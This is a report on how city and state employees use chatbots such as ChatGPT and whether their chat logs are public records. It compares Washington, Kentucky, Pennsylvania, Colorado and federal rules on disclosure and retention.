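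If the employee did break a rule, it was probably a purchasing rule. Lund said that whatever the investigator found, staff could not use AI or anything else to get around the city's purchasing policies. Bellingham had no final AI policy when the employee wrote the prompts, but rigging a contract would have broken its purchasing rules anyway.

### Breach, or no rule to break?

Seattle doesn't authorize city employees to use ChatGPT, but logs showed that some had tried it, mainly to draft emails, presentations and grant applications (Sanford, 2026, *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption*). They had few alternatives. In March 2026, about 500 people were testing Microsoft Copilot. The only other chatbot that had passed the city's privacy and security review was a support tool for mapping software, which a limited number of staff used.

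The same kind of conduct can break a rule in one city but not in another. The table groups the main cases by the rule that applied.

| What staff did | Rule that applied | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT for work in Seattle | Staff had no authorization to use it | Yes |
| Sent an unlabelled AI letter to a member of Congress from Everett | City guidance on labelling | Yes, but only of advice |
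| Entered code for tracking encampments in Bellingham | City training on confidential information | Probably |
| Wrote a HUD application with ChatGPT in Everett | No known HUD rule; the city's labelling guidance might apply | Unclear |
| Sent an unlabelled AI reply to a resident in Bellingham | None on labelling | No |
| Wrote requirements to favor a vendor in Bellingham | Purchasing law and policy | No published finding |

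Some conduct in the logs may have broken rules that predate generative AI. One employee gave ChatGPT the campaign website of their boss's political opponent and asked for arguments against voting for that opponent. Governments commonly forbid staff to use public resources for campaigns.

Kingsland, Georgia, had no AI policy when its city manager, Lee Spell, had ChatGPT write local laws. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* describes how Spell wanted rules for data centers and found a set that another Georgia county had considered. Spell also asked ChatGPT to reword an email so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. An AI policy might have required Spell to disclose ChatGPT's role in writing the ordinances, but it would not have settled the more important question about the email, which is whether the city had broken the law.

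Reporters elsewhere have since copied the Washington records request. Some have struggled to get records, but reporters in Chattanooga, Tennessee, obtained a large set and found similar patterns, according to Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*. Staff in both Chattanooga and Bellingham had used AI to help write their city's AI policy.

A group at Stanford University plans to file hundreds of requests with state, federal and foreign governments and collect the logs in one repository. Researchers could then measure how common each kind of use is, instead of relying on the cities that answered first. The stories also led the council of Snohomish County, which includes Everett, to decide that the county needed an AI policy. About 40 residents will meet as a citizens' assembly to study the subject and write the policy.

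### What employees tell surveys

Surveys cover far more people than the logs do, but they depend on what people are willing to admit. In Boston's spring 2025 survey of its own workforce, 60% of respondents reported using AI at least weekly. Employees may be reluctant to report unapproved use to their employer, even anonymously. The 52 New York municipal leaders whom Croce and Siddiki surveyed at Syracuse University had less reason to hide anything, but a mayor or town supervisor may not know whether the clerk uses AI.

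Neither survey measures shadow AI, which is AI that employees use for work without their employer's approval or knowledge. The survey of 35 officials in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs comes closer, because it found that more than a quarter were using free personal accounts for work. But most respondents had no policy on generative AI, so few could have been breaking one.

The largest recent survey of public employees has the same difficulty. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, based largely at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. They published the results in November 2026 as *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* Of the 950 Americans, about a third worked in local government and 39% in education.

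Seventy percent of the American respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 32% reported that their organization had adopted AI. So at least 38% had used it in organizations that, as far as they knew, had not adopted AI. This is good evidence that individuals took up AI faster than their employers did. They didn't necessarily break rules, though, since an employer can allow free tools without formally adopting any, roughly as Bellingham did.

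The sample probably overstates generative AI use. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join online studies, and its members are likely more comfortable with new technology than the average public employee. They did not weight the answers to match the workforce. The answers were also more than a year and a half old by December 2026, and some governments had since introduced policies or approved tools.

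KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. These figures cover all kinds of employers, so they don't give a rate for city halls, but they suggest that the missing labels in Washington were not unusual. The true rate of breaches could be higher, because employees who have never read their employer's policy may not know they are breaking it.

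### Do employees know the rules?

More than half of the public workers in the ten-country survey, including 55% of the Americans, thought there was not enough guidance on using AI. Technology and digital services was the only profession in which a majority had heard of any of the documents named in the survey.

The documents on the list were all national or international, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with no city or county policies among them. A clerk in San José could know the city's guidelines well and still recognize nothing on the list, so the low figures are very weak evidence about whether local staff know their local rules.

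The answers may also be unreliable. Nine percent of the Americans claimed to know Britain's Generative AI Framework for HM Government, compared with 8% of the British respondents. American public workers are unlikely to know the document better than British ones do. Some people probably ticked titles that sounded familiar, and Esnaashari and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have exaggerated their awareness to look good.

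The comparison between jobs may be more reliable, because people in every job were similarly tempted to exaggerate. Frontline workers were somewhat more likely than others to use generative AI (71% versus 64%) but less likely to know the guidelines. Supervisors used it more than the people they managed and knew more of the rules. Esnaashari and colleagues therefore recommend spreading guidance through supervisors, adding it to staff training and attaching it to the tools.

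Attaching a rule to the tool is probably the most useful of these for a small city. A reminder beside the chat box could have reached the Bellingham employee as they pasted in the encampment code, though it would have needed to mention computer code to help much. Guidance through supervisors depends more on the supervisor. In Everett, for example, Franklin sent the drone letter and later couldn't remember whether her staff had told her that AI wrote it.

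## Can the public obtain officials' chatbot logs?

In 2023 a requester asked the police department in Kent, Washington, for every ChatGPT session its employees had held on city-owned devices or used in their jobs. By 9 August the city had released records, withheld some material and waived its fee, according to MuckRock's *ChatGPT chat history (Kent Police Department)* (2023). In September 2025 Josh Wood used almost the same words to ask Louisville, Kentucky, for the ChatGPT histories of its mayor's office. Louisville released nothing, and the state's attorney general upheld the refusal.

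Whether the public can obtain a city official's chatbot logs depends largely on the state, because each state has its own public records law and the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies. By September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether the public can obtain officials' chatbot conversations, the media lawyer Steve Zansberg wrote in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). For now, the main guidance comes from state offices that hear appeals and from lawyers who advise governments.

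### Is a chat log a public record?

A request for chat logs raises two legal questions, which courts have also considered for emails, recordings and web searches. The first is whether the log is a public record. The second is whether an exemption applies. The government must release a public record unless it can prove that one does.

Logs of officials' work conversations with chatbots are probably public records under most of the state laws that lawyers have examined. North Carolina's law covers anything officials make or receive in connection with public business. Coates' Canons' *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026) concludes that the law covers prompts and outputs, because employees make the prompts and receive the outputs. The law also covers images, audio and meeting transcripts that staff produce with AI.

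California's public records law applies to writings about public business that an agency prepares, uses or retains. Choi (2026), in *Public Records Act Meets AI*, applies each verb to chatbots: employees prepare prompts, use the outputs in their work, and may retain the logs. Choi is advising public agencies, which often have reasons to prefer a narrower reading. The advice doesn't discuss exemptions, so it helps a requester argue that the law covers the logs, but not that an agency must release them. A request to one California city for its generative AI records was still pending when Choi wrote in April 2026.

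Washington's definition of a public record is similarly broad. The law firm Schwabe's *Navigating the Digital Tide* cites *Belenski v. Jefferson County*, a 2015 case in which the court held that automatic internet access logs were public records. Those logs only tracked when an agency's computers went online. A chatbot prompt is a stronger example of a public record because an employee typed it for work.

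The Florida League of Cities' *Top Legal Issues Checklist* says a prompt about city business can be a public record, just like a memo in Word. The League's earlier guide, *Legal 101*, says broad exemptions are rare in Florida, although security information and genuine trade secrets remain protected. Both documents are general education for cities, so they would not bind a judge.

A city might object that it doesn't have the logs, because OpenAI or Microsoft stores them. North Carolina's Court of Appeals rejected a similar argument in 2023, according to Coates' Canons. The consulting firm Ernst & Young had surveyed Charlotte's council members and kept their answers on its own servers. Charlotte argued that the answers weren't public records because the council members had received only a link to the firm's website, and that the city didn't possess them. The court disagreed on both points,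 and treated the city's contractual right to get the data on request as possession.

The same reasoning could cover a chatbot log if the account gives the government or the employee a right to retrieve it. It could reasonably extend to personal accounts, since North Carolina already treats work messages on an employee's own phone as potential public records. Even then, the logs may be impossible to find.

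Zansberg argues that, besides the logs, the public is entitled to know about the data and algorithms a chatbot uses, because these also shape its answers. That is a reasonable demand when a city commissions its own system for scoring residents. It would probably fail for ChatGPT, because a city with a subscription has no copy of the training data and no right to demand one.

### Governments that released their logs

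Washington State has produced the most records. Its cities released thousands of pages to the reporters who documented how staff used ChatGPT, although Seattle was releasing its records slowly, in installments, according to OPB.

Washington did so even though, like many states, it has an exemption for preliminary drafts and notes. *"Preliminary" by Policy* (Brummett, 2026), a post on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, describes Washington's exemption as similar in wording to Kentucky's and notes that Washington's courts see its purpose as protecting frank discussion. But the exemption covers only drafts and notes that express opinions or recommend policies, and the courts treat it as ending once the agency acts on a recommendation. It would be hard to use for a grant letter that the mayor has already signed and sent. Bellingham and Everett did redact some logs, but for narrower reasons,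 such as protecting a detective's open case.

Governments elsewhere have released logs too. The Texas Department of Transportation released many employee conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, Zansberg reported. In Kingsland, Georgia, city manager Lee Spell exported the entire history of his free account, which held 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

Kingsland was unusual. In autumn 2026 Steven Hsieh, the reporter who obtained Spell's history, sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments for chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Some refused, citing legal privileges, and many were still searching when Transformer published his article in late November. A handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Hsieh didn't publish how many governments gave each response, so the refusal rate is unknown. His requests also concerned lawmaking, where officials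 are more likely to claim a privilege than for routine email.

### How Kentucky reached the opposite answer

Wood asked for all ChatGPT histories from Louisville's mayor's office since 1 January 2025. The city refused the whole request under the state's preliminary draft exemption, and Wood appealed to the attorney general. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025), issued on 19 November, upheld the refusal. The office's reasoning runs as follows:

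1. Kentucky's law exempts preliminary drafts and notes.
2. These stay exempt after the agency finishes its work. Kentucky's courts have held that preliminary investigative materials become public if an agency adopts them as part of its action, but the office did not apply that rule to drafts. In its view, an agency that approves a final version rejects the earlier ones.
3. Notes include most emails and chat messages between colleagues. A 1978 opinion from the same office also compared them to yellow pads full of outlines and doodles.
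4. ChatGPT is the newest tool of this kind. Employees type prompts to brainstorm or to start a draft, so prompts are like notes.
5. Louisville's policy requires a person to review everything AI generates. An output therefore can't be the city's final document, which makes it a preliminary draft every time.
6. Prompts and outputs together make up the chat history, so the city could withhold all of it.

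The reasoning about outputs depends on Louisville's policy, as a footnote makes explicit. The office found only that a ChatGPT output could not record an agency's final action in Louisville, where a person must review it afterwards. The reasoning about prompts doesn't depend on the policy, so a Kentucky city with no AI rules could still call its prompts notes, but it would have a weaker case for withholding the outputs.

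The footnote probably matters most for chatbots like New York City's, whose answers reached the public without review. A Kentucky city could not easily call such answers drafts.

One of Wood's two arguments against the refusal was that typing into ChatGPT is a conversation with an outside entity, while the exemption is supposed to protect frank discussion among public employees. He relied on a 2018 decision by the attorney general's office. The office replied that that decision concerned communications with people outside an agency, under a different part of the law, and that Louisville's logs only documented its use of a software tool.

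Federal judges have disagreed on a similar question, whether material prepared with a chatbot for a lawsuit or criminal case is protected from the other side. A May 2026 brief from the National Association of Attorneys General describes two rulings from that February. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant's documents from the free version of Claude were not protected, partly because the vendor's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' data and share it with others. A federal court in Michigan protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT logs, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

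Kentucky's office took much the same view as the Michigan court. Rakoff's reasoning would help a requester like Wood, at least if staff used consumer accounts, because it is harder to call a conversation internal when the vendor may reuse it. The Kentucky decision doesn't discuss which version of ChatGPT the mayor's office used. Neither federal case involved public records law, so both are useful only as comparisons.

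Wood also argued that chats lose their preliminary status once the city adopts them in a final action. The office answered that any ideas the city adopts will appear in the final document, which the public can request. But that document may not explain why the city made its decision. In Bellingham's billing contract, for instance, the public could read the requirement aimed at Origin, but only the chat log showed the reason for it.

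Wood had 30 days to appeal the decision to a circuit court. The ruling settles for now how the attorney general's office will treat similar appeals, but a judge could still read the exemption more narrowly.

### When a review rule hides the review

Governments require human review so that a person remains responsible for what AI produces. In Louisville, that requirement was the reason the public could not see ChatGPT's output. The decision relies on the city's account of its policy and of how staff use ChatGPT, and doesn't mention anyone checking the logs to see whether staff had reviewed the answers.

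A policy is weak evidence that employees follow it, as KPMG's survey and Everett's ChatGPT-written support letters suggest. If Louisville's staff sent out text without reading it, the attorney general's reasoning would not hold for that text, but a requester would need the log to find out whether they had.

The Brummett post warns that a carefully written policy may let agencies shield their AI use from the public. It notes that agencies have used the same exemption to withhold the governor's daily schedule, tapes of a county school board's meetings and discussions of a merger between a university and a private hospital.

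Even so, Brummett calls the principles behind the decision "doctrinally sound" and advises agencies on using them. Brummett recommends that an agency wanting to release only finished documents require human review, ban copying and pasting of AI responses, define AI interactions as help with drafting, and train its staff. A ban on copying and pasting would change what employees do, but defining every chat as drafting help would only relabel the chats, some of which plainly aren't drafting. Brummett acknowledges that a policy alone probably wouldn't decide a case and that Kentucky law forbids agencies from subverting the Open Records Act by obstructing access.

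Many cities could make Louisville's argument under their existing policies. If Maryland and Texas followed Kentucky's reasoning, most chatbot outputs in Baltimore and Austin would count as drafts because of those cities' review rules. Kingsland, which has no AI policy, released everything. Adopting better rules could therefore make a city less open, though probably no one who wrote a review requirement intended that.

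Cities can avoid this by adding one sentence to their policies saying that the review requirement does not determine whether a log is exempt. A more useful rule would have reviewers save the AI's last answer with the version they approved. Anyone comparing the two could see what the reviewer changed, though identical texts wouldn't prove that the reviewer had failed to read the answer.

### Pennsylvania's ruling

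WITF, a public media station, asked more than two dozen Pennsylvania state agencies for their employees' ChatGPT logs. According to WPSU, Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, arguing that the chats were notes and working papers that employees made solely for their own use, and that they were internal deliberations before a decision. In February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals over refused requests, largely agreed.

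The station received one log from a pilot program in which 175 employees used ChatGPT. That log, the article summary, raised doubts about the governor's undisclosed use of AI in the housing plan. The public could not have questioned the plan without it, and nobody outside the administration knows whether the withheld logs would raise other questions.

Pennsylvania's administration, like Louisville, lets staff use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews. WPSU noted that if every employee follows that rule, most AI use could be exempt from disclosure, because the governor's office had described the chats as research and initial drafting. Philip Hensley-Robin of Common Cause Pennsylvania, a good-government group, said it was unclear whether the administration follows its own disclosure rule.

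Pennsylvania's ruling leaves more room for future requests than Kentucky's. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's news media association, said that every AI chat is still "presumptively public" unless the agency proves otherwise. She expects that no simple test will work for all of them. The case involved state agencies, but the office that decided it also hears appeals involving local governments, so Pennsylvania cities will probably try the same arguments.

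### Colorado's stricter test

Zansberg reported that Colorado Springs refused to give a television station the mayor's chatbot conversations. The city cited exemptions for work product that staff assemble for elected officials and for deliberative material, but neither clearly fits.

Colorado's Court of Appeals read the work product exemption narrowly in 2024, in a dispute over a draft financial report in Durango. The city's interpretation would "sweep in virtually all documents produced by any city department", the court wrote, according to Colorado Politics (2024). The judges cautioned that they might have decided differently if Durango had better explained how much control its elected officials had over the report. Colorado Springs could try to give that explanation, but if the mayor typed the prompts personally, it is difficult to see which staff member assembled the work for the mayor.

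The exemption for deliberative material has a demanding test from a 1998 ruling in an earlier case involving Colorado Springs. According to the Colorado Municipal League's *Bright Light of Public Scrutiny*, the exemption protects material "so candid or personal" that disclosure would probably stifle honest discussion within the agency, and the government must provide an index of what it withholds.

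A request to soften the tone of an email would probably fail that test, while a mayor's frank assessment of a department head might pass it. Kentucky's office treated Louisville's entire chat history as exempt because of the kind of record it was. Colorado's approach takes more work because someone has to read the chats, but it gives the public a rough idea of what the city is withholding.

Like Colorado Springs, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has claimed this kind of protection for chats, using the federal version to refuse a request for the AI prompts and responses behind its policies.

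### One complaint in four states

Suppose a resident emails her city to complain that crews keep skipping trash pickup on her street. An employee pastes the email into a chatbot, asks for an apologetic reply, changes a few words and sends it. City policy requires staff to review AI output. A reporter later asks for the chat log. The table shows the likely result of that request in four states.

| State | Employee's prompt | Chatbot's answer | What might change the result |
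|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Release | Release | The city may redact specific protected details |
| North Carolina | Release | Release | Another law makes something in the email confidential, or the city has lawfully deleted the log |
| Kentucky | Withhold as a note | Withhold as a preliminary draft | A court rejects the attorney general's reading, or the city has no review rule |
| Pennsylvania | Probably withhold | Probably withhold | The city fails to prove that an exemption applies |

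The Washington result is the most certain, because Bellingham released a very similar log, the one behind its reply to Bre Garcia.

In North Carolina, the employee wrote the prompt and received the answer while doing city business, and a complaint about trash is unlikely to contain anything confidential. The reporter's main risk is that the log no longer exists, because the state's retention schedules sometimes let staff destroy drafts after approving the final version.

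In Kentucky, the answer was a draft because policy required a person to review it, no matter how many words the employee changed or whether the review took only three seconds. The city might also try to withhold the emails, because the same exemption mentions correspondence with private individuals. The exemption does not include correspondence that gives notice of an agency's final action, but an apology for missed trash pickup may not announce any action.

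The outcome is hardest to predict in Pennsylvania. The employee could plausibly call the chat a working paper for personal use, because nobody else saw it. The claim that the chat was deliberation before a decision is much weaker, since the employee was deciding only how to apologize. A city that relied on that claim alone might well lose.

The resident already has the reply, so the dispute is about the prompt, which would show whether the employee told the chatbot that crews had missed the street or asked it to write something sympathetic without checking. In Kentucky, and probably in Pennsylvania, she and the reporter could find out only if the city chose to tell them.

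### Candid drafting and public oversight

Governments have good reasons to keep drafts private. If staff expect strangers to read every early idea, they may stop suggesting unpopular ones or writing them down. Early notes can also mislead people about what an agency eventually decided.

Chatbots make some of this worse, because people use them to think through ideas. A planner might ask for the best arguments against her own housing proposal, and the log could make it look as though she opposed it. An employee who doesn't understand a budget term might rather ask a chatbot than the finance director, but not if the question could end up in the newspaper. Some staff would probably move to personal accounts, which are harder for the city to search.

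AI tools can also create a record of a conversation that would leave none if held by phone. Coates' Canons gives the example of a county manager who discusses a department's funding with its head over Microsoft Teams. The topic is politically sensitive but not confidential. If either of them turns on transcription, the county may have to release the transcript, including any errors.

These concerns are weaker for a chatbot than for a meeting, though. The exemptions mainly protect colleagues who might otherwise hesitate to disagree with each other, whereas in a chatbot conversation only the employee might hold back. Candor still matters when an employee is testing policy options, but it matters much less when they are asking for a politer email, and most of the Washington logs contained tasks of that second kind.

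Public access has also revealed conduct that governments had not discovered, such as the prompts behind Bellingham's billing contract. Exempting logs from disclosure doesn't prevent all oversight, since internal auditors can still read them, but auditors have to suspect something first or check at random.

Kentucky's protection is therefore too broad. A better rule would let governments withhold chats about an undecided policy until they decide it, and afterwards withhold only the parts whose release would discourage honest advice. Chats that produce letters, emails and other outgoing text should be available, with private details removed, once staff send the final version. Under this rule, Wood's request would have produced some records and probably some justified refusals.

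A rule like that would cost money because someone has to read each chat before releasing it, and an employee who uses a chatbot every day can generate hundreds. Reviewing Spell's 1,974 sessions at two minutes each would take about 66 hours. A small city could reduce the work by asking requesters to narrow their dates or subjects. It could also tell staff in advance that others may read their chats, as the National Association of Attorneys General recommends.

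*Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (Reason, 2026), which summarizes an article by Zansberg, predicts that costs, privileges and poor retention will shape future disputes. The 1978 opinion that Kentucky's attorney general relied on also says that employees may destroy their notes at will, so Louisville could lose in court and have no prompts left to release.

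## How long must AI records be kept, and can the government find them?

A government can release a chat log only if it still has the log and can find it. How long it must keep the log depends on its state's retention schedules, which list how long governments must keep each kind of public record. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Retention of records*, agencies need not keep every record they have created or used, and the required period varies with the record's content.

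Staff may delete a transitory record, one that is useful only briefly, as soon as they no longer need it. Many chatbot conversations are probably transitory, but a tool that automatically deletes old chats also deletes those that aren't.

### Content and function

The Washington State Archives published two short advice sheets on generative AI records in June 2024. *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* advises that prompts and outputs relating to public business are public records, even if the employee used a personal account. *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* rejects a single retention period for all of these records, comparing it to a single period for all letter-sized documents. It advises staff to consider instead what the conversation was about (its content) and why it took place (its function).

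Employees who use a chatbot as a sounding board can therefore treat the chat as brainstorming and delete it when it is no longer useful, but if they use it to develop an ordinance, they should keep the chat as long as other records of the ordinance's development.

King County, which includes Seattle, applies the principle to its own work in *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026). Records from developing policies, budgets and contracts must be kept for at least six years. Job postings, interview questions and correspondence about residents' complaints must be kept for at least three years, and internal reports and media releases for at least two. Records from brainstorming and ordinary drafting have no minimum retention period.

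A chat that isn't transitory doesn't always have to be kept for long, though. The state's archivists use strategic plans as an example of work that goes beyond brainstorming. But under King County's table, staff may delete records from developing a strategic plan once the county no longer needs them, which is also the rule for brainstorming.

The Texas State Library and Archives Commission advises governments to classify records made with AI as if a person had made them alone. A press release that a chatbot drafted is a public relations record, an AI notetaker's edited notes are staff meeting minutes, and a city website chatbot's exchanges with residents are general correspondence. Staff already know how to file these records, so the advice is easy to follow. But it concerns finished records and doesn't explain how long to keep the prompts used to make them.

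The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Records Management & Artificial Intelligence* recommends that agencies keep more records, including prompts, source data, test records and the criteria behind the outputs, the more they rely on AI to make decisions. If AI only helped write a document, the final version is the record and the early AI output may be transitory.

Indiana's archivists also ask nearly the same two questions as Washington's, and both call keeping everything "a strategy for chaos". One state probably borrowed from the other, though the principle is much older than chatbots.

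The Florida League of Cities offers the simplest system, in guidance from June 2026. Its *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* has three categories:

- **Transitory materials**, such as quick prompts and test runs, which staff may delete when they have served their purpose.
- **Working drafts** of official documents, which staff keep until the city issues the final version.
- **Decision-supporting outputs**, such as a summary or recommendation that directly informed a permit or budget decision, which staff keep as long as the records of that decision.

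An employee could learn these in a few minutes, but the last two overlap. For example, ChatGPT's text for the Bellingham billing contract was a draft of an official document, but it also influenced a contract award. If the city had treated the chat as a draft, staff could have deleted it as soon as the request for proposals went out.

### Are prompts like browser history?

Washington's local governments probably don't have to keep prompts by themselves, according to MRSC's *Open the Pod Bay Doors*. The state's schedule lets employees delete their browser history when they no longer need it, and the paper argues that the same category should cover prompts because a list of prompts does much the same job as a list of searches. The law firm Schwabe repeats the argument but treats outputs that employees go on to use as a separate matter.

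Washington State added the category in October 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, along with the categories for brainstorming and for drafting, according to Washington State Archives' *Summary of Changes* (2016). MRSC notes that the state still had no category specifically for AI as of October 2026.

The analogy to browser history works for a prompt like "What does this budget term mean?" but works badly for prompts that contain instructions or reasons. Browser history would not have shown that the Bellingham employee wanted to exclude a vendor. If the browser category applied, the employee could have deleted the chat the next day. Under King County's table, the chat would fall under the development of contracts, which has a six-year retention period.

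Washington State Archives' current *Local Government Common Records Retention Schedule (CORE)* (2024) lets staff discard preliminary drafts, but not drafts that the agency needs as evidence of due diligence or of consulting outsiders. This exception also strengthens the case for keeping such prompts.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because MRSC accepts that a longer period may apply when the output helps develop an ordinance or a plan. The remaining dispute is whether staff can keep the output and discard the prompt. Staff usually shouldn't discard the prompt if the output influenced a decision, because a recommendation to choose one company is hard to interpret without the question that produced it.

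### The federal rule

Federal agencies use a different definition of a record. The National Archives, which oversees their recordkeeping, issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) on 21 August. Under this guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. The law covers information that an agency makes or receives and has preserved, or should preserve, as evidence of its work or because the information itself is valuable.

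In one of the memo's scenarios, an employee asks a chatbot early research questions for a white paper. She leaves the chat history on in case she needs it, then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers. The National Archives concludes that the chat is probably not a record, so she can delete it without checking a retention schedule. If she worked for a city in Washington State, the same chat would be a public record, though a transitory one. She could still delete it, but the city would have to produce it if someone requested it while it existed.

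The difference is greater for free accounts. The National Archives does not necessarily regard a chat stored by ChatGPT as "received" by the agency unless an employee downloads it or otherwise captures it for official use. Washington's archivists treat it as a record as soon as an employee uses it for public business. A federal chat left on a vendor's servers may still be a record, though, because the memo also lists reliance in decision-making as a reason to treat material as one. Agencies may not have to keep such a chat for long. They may destroy an "intermediary" record, one that staff used to create another, once the later record exists.

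Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reported that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini are probably not federal records. The National Archives memo makes a narrower exclusion, which covers the commercial software itself. Prompts and outputs can be records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business.

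### One free account, three tasks

Suppose an employee of a small Washington city uses a free chatbot account for three tasks in early 2026. The table applies the state's records retention schedule for local governments to each task.

| Date and task | Category | Earliest lawful deletion | What survives if the employee deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January: brainstorms ideas for a job fair | Brainstorming and collaborating | When no longer needed | Possibly nothing, which is lawful |
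| 2 February: drafts and sends a letter answering a resident's question | Letter: advice or information. Chat: drafting and editing | Letter: 2 February 2028. Chat: usually when no longer needed | The letter, if the city kept a copy |
| 2 March: scores 40 job applications; the city fills the job on 1 May | Recruitment | 1 May 2029 | The applications, and any scores the employee copied elsewhere |

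The scoring chat matters most because the recruitment category explicitly covers scoring and ranking, and its three-year retention period matches the time limit for suing over employment discrimination. If a rejected applicant sued in early 2029, a city without the chat might have the scores but not the instructions that produced them. Most cities would not allow anyone to paste job applications into a free account, but breaking that rule doesn't remove the duty to keep the record.

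If these had been city grant applications, the city would keep records of denied applications for one year after the denial and records of successful ones for at least six years after the funding period. If the city used one chat to score both kinds, it would have to keep that chat for the longer period.

It would help if the employee opened a new chat for each task. If all three were in one long conversation, deleting the job fair ideas could also delete the scores.

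Now suppose the employee leaves on 30 June without deleting anything. The chats still exist, and the city must still keep the scoring chat as a public record, but it doesn't have the password. It would have to ask its former employee for a copy or try the vendor, whose terms may not entitle the city to one.

An approved tool that deletes conversations automatically could be worse at keeping records. King County's Copilot Chat stores conversations for 30 days, after which staff can't retrieve them. With that setting, the scoring chat would disappear on about 1 April, a month before the city filled the job and the three-year retention period began.

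### Breaches that nobody intends

King County warns its staff that the 30-day setting is not a legal retention period. The setting is based on the assumption that most chats are transitory, and staff have to save the rest themselves. They must copy each prompt and answer separately, paste them into another document and file it under the right category. Staff can also open the answers directly in Word, but this leaves out the prompts.

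An employee who forgets to do this, or wrongly thinks a chat is transitory, can put the county in breach without meaning to hide anything. A records request makes mistakes more serious. Under Washington's schedule, agencies may not destroy a record that someone has requested or that they reasonably expect to be involved in litigation, even if its retention period has ended. If a request arrived on day 29, the county would have about a day to stop the deletion or copy the chat, though the records might still be discoverable for a few more days.

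Washington's state agencies have already had this problem with Microsoft Teams. From 2021, many of them automatically deleted Teams chats after seven days, assuming employees would use them only for transitory messages. *State review of chat deletions policy has taken place — quietly* (Nixon, 2026) describes a 2021 memo in which a state lawyer warned one agency that it could not reliably preserve Teams chats for litigation. The state later paid $225,000 to settle a case in which the plaintiffs alleged that the child welfare department had deleted messages after a records request. The attorney general's office denied the allegations. Governor Bob Ferguson suspended the deletions in February 2025 for a six-month review, but had published no outcome by summer 2026.

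Jamie Nixon is an advocate for public access who sued the state over the policy, so the account is not neutral. The state's appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal in February 2026, partly because the issue was not one a court may decide (Erb, 2026, *Appeals Court rejects challenge to state auto-deleting chats*). The state Supreme Court turned down a further appeal in June. The dismissal rested on technical grounds, so it doesn't establish that seven-day deletion complies with the retention schedules.

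Nixon's practical objection applies equally to Copilot. State agencies and King County both relied on screenshots and copying to save important chats. These methods lose details such as when someone sent a message, and they depend on each employee recognizing at the time that a chat was worth keeping.

Governments can also lose records kept in employees' personal accounts. Washington's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employee's work texts on a private phone are public records, according to The Daily Herald's *Court*, and the state's archivists take the same view of personal chatbot accounts. The city is therefore responsible for records that it can't see, search or protect from deletion.

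A California city might have broken a different law, or none. In January 2026, in a case involving the city of Gilroy, the state's Supreme Court held that California's public records act does not itself require agencies to keep records they have withheld as exempt. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *City Not Required to Preserve Records Withheld as Exempt from Disclosure* explains that any such duty must come from other laws or the agency's own policies. A city that writes a retention rule for AI may therefore take on a duty it would not otherwise have, and could later break it.

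The Los Angeles Times is suing the city of Los Angeles in a related case. The newspaper first wanted the city to keep all texts about public business for at least two years. By early 2026 the court had narrowed the case to whether the city should have stopped employees from turning on automatic deletion, according to BKLW's *Court Further Trims L.A. Times Petition in Landmark Public Records Case*, an account by the city's lawyers. If the newspaper wins, cities may also have to control the history settings on employees' chatbots.

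Records can also disappear from official accounts when employees leave. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention deleted former employees' email 90 days after they left, although the approved retention period was three to seven years. *CDC Records Deletion Deemed "Likely Unlawful"* (Wiegert, 2025) reports that a judge found the practice "likely unlawful" and ordered the agency to stop while the case continued. A city could also delete records too early by closing a departing employee's Copilot account.

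### Work accounts, logs and exports

Cities can reduce these risks in several ways. San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) call for a separate account for city work, which keeps personal chats separate if someone files a records request. San Francisco's *GenAI Guidelines* (2025) strongly discourage consumer tools but don't ban them, so some records may still end up in consumer accounts.

Seattle's 2023 policy set the strictest requirements for retrieving AI records. As MRSC quotes it, every approved tool had to let the city retrieve and export all prompts and outputs, and employees had to keep those records or be able to produce them. Seattle also required departments to document how people reviewed AI output and keep that documentation, which could show whether a review had taken place. According to MRSC, the 2025 revision also covers public records.

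| Requirement | Who has it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Work account | City of San José; Indiana's state agencies, which bar personal accounts for state work | The city may still lack the password |
| Approval before sign-up | Town of Chapel Hill | Staff can sign up without asking |
| Log of AI use | City of San José, once per person for each type of use; the Florida League of Cities recommends a fuller log | A log does not preserve the conversation |
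| Export or copying | City of Seattle (2023), through the tool; King County, by hand | Somebody must save the chat before the tool deletes it |
| Employee keeps the records | City of Cambridge; City of Seattle (2023) | Records may leave with the employee |

The Florida league's suggested log would list the tool, date, department, general purpose, reviewer, any official document that used the output, and whether the chat involved confidential data. A clerk answering a records request could use the log to decide where to look. But for the Bellingham contract, the entry might have read "drafting vendor requirements", which would have raised no suspicion.

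San José's log has a different purpose, which is to help the city learn how useful generative AI is. One report for each type of use is enough for that, but the log would not help anyone find a particular chat.

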